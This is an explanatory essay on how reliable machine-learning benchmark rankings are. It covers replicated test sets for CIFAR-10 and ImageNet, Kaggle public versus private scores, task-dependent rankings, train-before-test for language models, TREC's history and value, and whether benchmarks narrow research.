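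The figure of 1.7 makes the newer CIFAR-10 models look more robust than they are. The best model's error rate nearly tripled, from 1.6% to 4.5%, while that of the random-features method less than doubled, from 14.4% to 26.9%. Accuracies close to 100% leave little room for differences in points. Recht and colleagues suggest a simple model that deals with this. Each classifier has a skill s, each picture has a difficulty, and the difficulties follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². If the chance of a correct answer is Φ(skill − difficulty), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, then

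accuracy = Φ[(s − μ) / √(σ² + 1)]

A test set with harder pictures has a higher μ. If σ stays the same, Φ⁻¹(accuracy) falls by the same amount for every classifier, so their order does not change. The CIFAR-10 results fit this well. For the seven models in the paper's main table, which range from 85.6% to 98.4% on the old test set, the fall is always between 0.42 and 0.47. By this measure, newer models dropped about as much as older ones.

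### Why every score fell

The new ImageNet pictures were harder, although their labels were correct. Crowdworkers had judged whether each candidate picture belonged to a given category. Recht and colleagues used the selection frequency, the share of workers who said yes, to draw three test sets from the same pool.

| Pictures chosen for each category | Mean selection frequency | Mean change in accuracy, in points |
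|---|---|---|
| Matched to the original ImageNet | 0.73 | −11.8 |
| Any with a frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 |
| The ten with the highest frequency | 0.93 | +2.1 |

The choice of photographs changed the average score by 14 points, which is about the full range of accuracy among nearly all the convolutional networks in the study. A claim such as "this model classifies 80% of photographs correctly" therefore depends heavily on how somebody filtered the photographs.

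The matched set's selection frequency was close to ImageNet's, so it was still unclear why the set was so much harder. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) traced most of the drop to noise in the matching. Suppose that crowdworkers pick clear photographs 90% of the time and unclear ones 50% of the time, and that 80% of ImageNet's photographs but only 20% of the Flickr candidates are clear. Among photographs that exactly eight out of ten workers picked, about 95% of ImageNet's will be clear, compared with only 52% of the candidates. The two groups have the same measured frequency, but the candidates include many unclear photographs that workers happened to pick unusually often.

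Engstrom and colleagues measured the frequencies again with 40 workers per picture and found 85.2% for ImageNet and 80.7% for the replication. After they corrected for this difference, only about 3.6 ± 1.5 points of the 11.7-point drop remained unexplained. Anyone who rebuilds a benchmark to check it can make the same mistake and blame the models for a fault in the new data.

Rankings have also held on pictures that differ more from the original ones. Freiesleben and Zezulka describe an experiment in which Salaudeen and Hardt trained six well-known image classifiers on ImageNot, an alternative to ImageNet. Newer methods brought similar gains on ImageNot, although absolute scores were much lower. However, the gains between models shrank when experts allowed several correct labels per picture, and about a fifth of ImageNet's pictures may need more than one. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude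 that ImageNet supports claims about which classifier is better much more than claims about how often a classifier is wrong.

These studies cover finished classifiers for the same kind of task. A self-supervised model also needs a prediction head, and changing the head can change how the models rank. The correlations Marks and colleagues found between ImageNet and other datasets are a better guide to how well a ranking of self-supervised image models holds on other datasets.

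### A second test set for 120 contests

Kaggle, which hosts machine-learning contests, provides a cleaner test of adaptation. It normally splits each contest's test set at random into a public and a private part. Contestants submit predictions for the whole set without knowing which examples are in which part. They see their public score during the contest, but the private score determines the winner. Because both parts come from the same source, harder pictures or a change in labelling can't explain a difference between the scores.

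*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared public and private scores in 120 classification contests, each with at least 1,000 submissions. In most of the 34 contests that used accuracy, the average difference was under two percentage points and was about as likely to favour the private score as the public one. Public scores closely tracked private ones even in the busiest contest, which drew 35,247 submissions. Among the top tenth of submissions in the four busiest contests, the typical gap was no more than about one percentage point.

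Five contests had larger gaps. In one, the organisers had not split the data into two comparable parts. The other four had test sets that were very small, or effectively so. One of these had about 4,000 brain recordings from only seven people, the same weakness as in the Alzheimer's dataset with four test subjects.

Chance inflates the best score more on a small test set than on a large one. Suppose a team submits 27 equally good models, each with a true accuracy of 80% and independent errors. On average, the best score will be about 0.8 points too high on 10,000 examples and about 8 points too high on 100. Real submissions tend to make similar mistakes, which reduces this inflation. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum.

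Some adaptation occurred. In several contests, public and private scores differed more often than expected by chance, especially among the best submissions. But some of these test sets had hundreds of thousands of examples, so even a tiny gap was statistically significant.

In theory, reusing a test set could do far more damage. *The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack in which somebody submits answers, sees the scores and combines the luckiest submissions. After i submissions on N examples, the attacker's advantage grows in proportion to √(i/N), even though the attacker has learned nothing about the task. Contestants usually submit models that they expect to work, which limits how much they can gain from this kind of luck. Recht and colleagues suggest a related explanation, that standard training methods may produce too few different kinds of model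 for anyone to find one that fits only the test set.

Roelofs and colleagues question whether limiting submissions makes results more reliable. Their evidence supports this doubt for large test sets, but not for small or noisy ones, such as a few thousand votes on Chatbot Arena, where private testing also gives some developers more chances than others. They compared scores, not ranks, because nearly tied contestants can change places by chance. Their study therefore doesn't show that the order of two entries a tenth of a point apart is reliable.

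Moritz Hardt, a co-author of the Kaggle study, points out in *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* that statisticians advised people to lock test sets away, but machine-learning researchers put them online. He calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". The replications and the Kaggle results help to explain why publishing test sets did less harm than statisticians expected.

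### Other tasks, other winners

A ranking that survives new examples of one task may still change when the tasks change. Dehghani and colleagues recalculated the rankings on several benchmarks using only some of the tasks. They compared many of the rankings using Kendall's τ, a rank correlation that counts the pairs of models that two rankings put in the same order:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / (all pairs)

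A τ of 0.60 means that the rankings agree on 80% of pairs, if there are no ties.

| Benchmark | Models | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SuperGLUE | over 55 | every choice of four of the eight tasks | six different winners |
| VTAB | 32 | each task against all 19 | mean τ of about 0.60, negative for some tasks |
| Long Range Arena (long texts and images) | 11 | each of five tasks against the full score | four winners, none of them the overall winner |
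| RL Unplugged (Atari games) | 7 | each game against the median of 46 | mean τ of about 0.49 |

Of the 70 possible sets of four SuperGLUE tasks, almost 60 each ranked the leading models in a different order. Some of this variation may be due to chance, since many of the models were variants of the same architecture and close competitors can swap places by chance. The counts don't separate such changes from real differences in what the models do well. The negative correlations on VTAB are stronger evidence that rankings depend on the choice of tasks, since a task with a negative τ ranks more pairs of models in the opposite order from the full benchmark than in the same order.

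The lottery results are compatible with those of Recht and colleagues, who changed the images but kept the task. A leaderboard's order is fairly safe evidence of how models will rank on more data of the same kind, but much weaker evidence of how they will rank on a different kind of task.

Dehghani and colleagues also argue that researchers have little freedom to choose their tasks, because reviewers ask for results on the popular benchmarks. They checked papers with more than 500 citations on improving pretrained language models, and every one reported GLUE results. Seven of GLUE's nine tasks require comparing two pieces of text. They think this favours Transformers, which can compare every word in one text with every word in the other, and that different tasks might have encouraged work on other architectures. This is plausible, but showing it would take an experiment with a different benchmark.

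### Training every model before the test

Language models may disagree across benchmarks partly because some have been trained more for certain tests. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) call this training on the test task. A developer might add many multiple-choice questions to the training data without including any test items. They propose fine-tuning every model on the same task data before comparing them. After this was done for MMLU, newer and older models followed the same relationship between scale and accuracy, according to a summary by the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. So the newer models' apparent lead at a given scale had come largely from training on the test task.

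Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, applied this remedy to 61 openly available models and 24 benchmarks. They fine-tuned each model for each benchmark with three learning rates and kept the version that did best on validation data, which gave them 1,464 fine-tuned models. They compared the resulting rankings with those from testing the models without this fine-tuning.

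| Mean Kendall's τ | Tested as they were | After the same training |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs of the 24 benchmarks | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| NQ-Open (factual questions) against the others | 0.23 | 0.74 |
| The two mathematics benchmarks | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| Perplexity on recent texts against the benchmarks | 0.48 | 0.74 |

Sixty-one models form 1,830 pairs. On average, two benchmarks ranked roughly 440 of these pairs in opposite orders before the training and 220 after it. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

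Zhang and colleagues found that a model's perplexity before fine-tuning predicted its rank on the benchmarks afterwards, with an average τ of 0.78 for models without instruction training. Much of the agreement between rankings must therefore come from something the models learned in pretraining, not just from fine-tuning making them more alike. For models with instruction training, the average τ was only 0.51.

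Model size probably explains much of this agreement. The models range from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, so it isn't surprising that benchmarks rank them similarly after training. A single factor accounted for 86% of the variation in scores after training, up from 70% before, and that factor rose with the amount of computation used in pretraining. The results are therefore less informative about models of equal size, which researchers need to compare pretext tasks. Zhang and colleagues also excluded six benchmarks because of anomalies in fine-tuning, such as too many models failing to improve, and this may have raised the agreement somewhat.

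VTAB's models also train on each task before the test, yet rankings on single tasks agreed only moderately with the overall ranking. Training every model the same way evidently removes one source of disagreement but leaves real differences between tasks. Models entered in GLUE were also fine-tuned on common training sets, so training before the test revives an older practice, but now with the same recipe for every model.

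The main practical obstacles are computing time, benchmarks that no longer come with training data, and companies that don't let outsiders fine-tune their models. On computing time, Zhang and colleagues reply that evaluators would need fewer benchmarks if the rankings agreed. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) addresses the lack of training data with a form of reinforcement learning that needs no separate training set. This method brought the rankings on two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MathQA, into similar agreement.

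*Leaderboard Incentives* offers a theoretical argument for the same remedy. It treats a leaderboard as a game between developers who can put effort into preparing for the test. The paper proves that with current benchmarks the game has no Nash equilibrium, which means that at least one developer could always gain by changing its own preparation alone. If the organisers tune every model before the test, the game has exactly one equilibrium under mild conditions, and that equilibrium ranks the models by their underlying quality. This result applies only where organisers can tune the models, which rules out many commercial systems.

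### From a mailed dataset to TREC

The second claim, that shared tests speed up research, has a longer history. In 1959, Bill Highleyman set out many of the principles of benchmarking in his doctoral thesis on recognising handwritten characters. According to Freiesleben and Zezulka, he also mailed his dataset to other researchers. Benchmarks fell out of use in the 1970s and returned in the late 1980s, when DARPA wanted to know whether the research it funded was making progress. AI researchers had repeatedly promised that machines would be able to translate or see within a few years, but had not delivered them. In DARPA's speech-recognition programme, teams worked from the same recordings, and the US standards agency, now called NIST, scored their systems on unseen recordings.

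DARPA and NIST then applied the approach to text search. Researchers had been testing systems on collections of at most about 12,000 documents. NIST's *Shared data and community evaluations* explains that larger collections were too expensive for a single group, partly because each group had to build its own. In 1991, DARPA asked NIST for a collection of around a million documents. NIST researcher Donna Harman suggested making it public and holding a workshop to compare systems. The first Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) followed in 1992, with about 750,000 documents.

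To score a search system, people must judge which documents are relevant to each query, but nobody could read 750,000 documents for every query. NIST therefore used the participants' results to choose which documents to label. This made a large test practical, but a document that no participant found might never get a label, which can count against a later system that does find it.

The best measurement of progress at TREC comes from its early years. *Economic Impact Assessment of NIST's Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) Program* (Rowe, Wood and colleagues, 2010) cites a 1997 study in which Buckley, Singhal and Mitra tested each year's improvements on the original 1992 collection. Most systems had improved significantly, and the group's own system, SMART, had gained 20% to 25% a year on one of the main tasks. Easier documents can't explain the gain, because the collection stayed the same,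 but it may partly reflect the years that SMART's developers had had access to that collection. NIST reports that TREC participants have doubled the number of useful documents a search returns.

### How much was TREC worth?

NIST commissioned Rowe and colleagues, most of whom worked at the research institute RTI International, to estimate the economic value of TREC from 1991 to 2009. They interviewed experts and surveyed search researchers in companies, universities, non-profit organisations and government. The survey asked how people had used TREC's data and methods, how much they valued the benefits, and how TREC had affected their systems. Rowe and colleagues then compared the estimated benefits with a hypothetical history in which neither NIST nor any other public agency had supported TREC.

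According to the passage NIST quotes from the study, each dollar that NIST and its partners invested brought researchers at least $3.35 to $5.07 in benefits. Link, Rowe and Wood (2011) estimated that all US public support for research on text search came to only about $29 million over two decades.

A return of this size is believable because hundreds of groups can use a collection that a public agency has paid for once. But the estimate is based on what researchers thought the benefits were worth, and those who had built their work around TREC may have overestimated how much worse off they would have been without it. Part of the benefit was also lower research costs, which aren't the same as faster scientific progress.

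A shared test can become less relevant to a field even while researchers continue to use it. Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, wrote that TREC "revitalized" research on text search. But he told the RTI team that it had less influence on web search from the early 2000s, when search companies were working with much larger collections than TREC could offer.

### Progress that did not add up

Research on TREC's own collections later showed that shared data aren't enough to ensure progress. *Improvements That Don't Add Up* (Armstrong, Moffat, Webber and Zobel, 2009) collected the results that conference papers had reported on TREC collections over about a decade, starting in 1998. Dozens of papers reported improvements, many of them statistically significant, but the scores as a whole showed little sign of rising. The papers usually compared a new method with a weak baseline, often one that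 would have ranked in the bottom half of the original TREC systems.

In an invented example, the best existing system scores 0.30. One paper improves its baseline from 0.20 to 0.24, and another improves a different baseline from 0.21 to 0.25. Each makes a fair comparison with its own baseline and reports a gain of about 20% on a public collection with a standard metric. But a reader who sees only one of the papers wouldn't know that its method still scores well below the best system.

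These researchers used the same documents, queries and metrics, but they did not routinely compare new methods with the best earlier result. A leaderboard shows that result to every author and reviewer. Armstrong and colleagues proposed something similar, an online database of results.

*A Metric Learning Reality Check* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2020) found a related problem in image research. Metric learning trains a model to give similar pictures similar representations. Papers had claimed large advances over several years, in some cases more than double the accuracy of decade-old methods. But some of the newer methods ran on better networks than the older ones they were compared with, and researchers had often used the test set to decide when to stop training. When Musgrave and colleagues gave all the methods the same network and a comparable search over settings, the newer methods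 were at best slightly ahead.

In both cases, researchers mistook differences in protocol or baseline for progress, but that doesn't show that a leaderboard would have produced better methods. It might only have revealed earlier that the field wasn't advancing, which would still have saved work and might have led researchers to try other approaches.

### Separating a leaderboard from everything else

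Fields with famous leaderboards have often advanced quickly, but it is hard to tell how much the rankings contributed. The best error rate in the ImageNet contest, which allowed five guesses per picture, fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.57% in 2015. During the same years, researchers gained faster processors, larger datasets and much more funding from technology companies. ImageNet also supplied over a million labelled training pictures, which would have been useful even without a ranking. TREC came with new collections, common methods and an annual meeting, so even a perfect estimate of its overall value wouldn't isolate the ranking's contribution.

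Progress may also make leaderboards popular, because researchers are more likely to enter a contest when their methods have begun to work. Before-and-after comparisons can't show whether a leaderboard caused progress or became popular because of it.

Contests in other sciences show that a shared test doesn't guarantee fast progress. In the Fragile Families Challenge, teams submitted 160 models that used 15 years of survey data to predict how teenagers' lives had turned out. On a scale where 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than guessing the average, the best models scored 0.23 for material hardship and 0.19 for school grades. CASP, a contest for predicting the shapes of proteins, began in 1994, more than two decades before Google DeepMind's AlphaFold far outperformed earlier methods there. CASP gave AlphaFold's developers a trusted way to prove their result, but its existence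 alone can't explain why the breakthrough came when it did.

A funder could run a more direct test by releasing 40 new datasets of similar size and difficulty, opening leaderboards for a randomly chosen half, and keeping a second hidden test set for each dataset. After three years, it would score the best published method for each dataset on that set. If methods had improved more on the datasets with leaderboards, the leaderboards would be the likely cause. Even then, total progress might be unchanged, because researchers could have moved to those datasets from the other half.

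None of the studies above has a design like this. The TREC assessment comes closest because it estimates what would have happened without the programme, but it does so by asking people. The claim that shared tests make comparison easier has good support, but it is much less certain that the rankings themselves speed up a field.

### Do benchmarks narrow research?

Faster progress on a benchmark may also hold back other kinds of progress. Koch and Peterson (2024) argue this in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, using interviews, archives and computational analysis. In most sciences, they write, researchers judge a result slowly and by many standards, such as accuracy, simplicity and how well it explains something. In AI, benchmarks replaced much of this with a single standard, predictive accuracy. The change made progress easy to see and let newcomers contribute quickly. It also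 rewarded whatever raised accuracy most reliably, which from 2012 meant larger neural networks trained on more data.

Koch and Peterson call the result a monoculture because the field, like a farm that plants one crop, became very productive but gave up variety. They say larger models are harder to explain, use more electricity and need so much data that collecting it often violates privacy or copyright. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a review of criticisms of AI evaluation, summarises their evidence that several older approaches, including support vector machines and Bayesian networks, faded quickly from around 2014. It also quotes their explanation that "the safest research choice becomes incrementally advancing proven methods".

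A new approach usually starts out worse than one that thousands of people have tuned. If publication depends on beating the best score, researchers have little reason to stay with the new approach long enough to improve it. Neural networks might never have caught up if everyone had dropped them when other methods were ahead.

Older methods may have faded because neural networks worked better, including outside the benchmarks. Koch and Peterson's chronology also complicates their case. They date the benchmarking era from 1987 and the dominance of deep learning from 2012. In the 25 years between, benchmarks helped many kinds of statistical methods displace symbolic AI, which had dominated before. Shared tests are therefore compatible with a variety of methods. Concentration on one approach seems to require something more, such as a method that keeps improving with more data and computing power.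 Koch and Peterson themselves give those resources most of the credit for deep learning's rise.

Koch and Peterson write that before benchmarks, early AI researchers had many theories of intelligence and large grants with little oversight. They split into rival camps that couldn't settle their disagreements, and funders eventually lost patience. With a shared test, researchers who disagreed about what intelligence is could still agree on which program recognised more words. Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026) ask what a field loses when it concentrates its evaluation, but they also call benchmarking a pragmatic alternative to such debates and do not argue that it was a mistake.

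This way of settling disputes is easy because nobody has to accept, or even understand, a rival's theory to check a score. It works only for questions the score covers. A ranking by accuracy can't show whether a hospital should prefer a slightly less accurate model that people can inspect, and researchers who publish only the ranking will tend to neglect that question.

Organisers can reduce this pressure by reporting more than one measure, as SUPERB's 2022 challenge did with model size and computation. Extra measures help less when an approach initially scores worse on all of them. Such work needs reviewers and funders who will judge it for some years by what it explains or makes possible.
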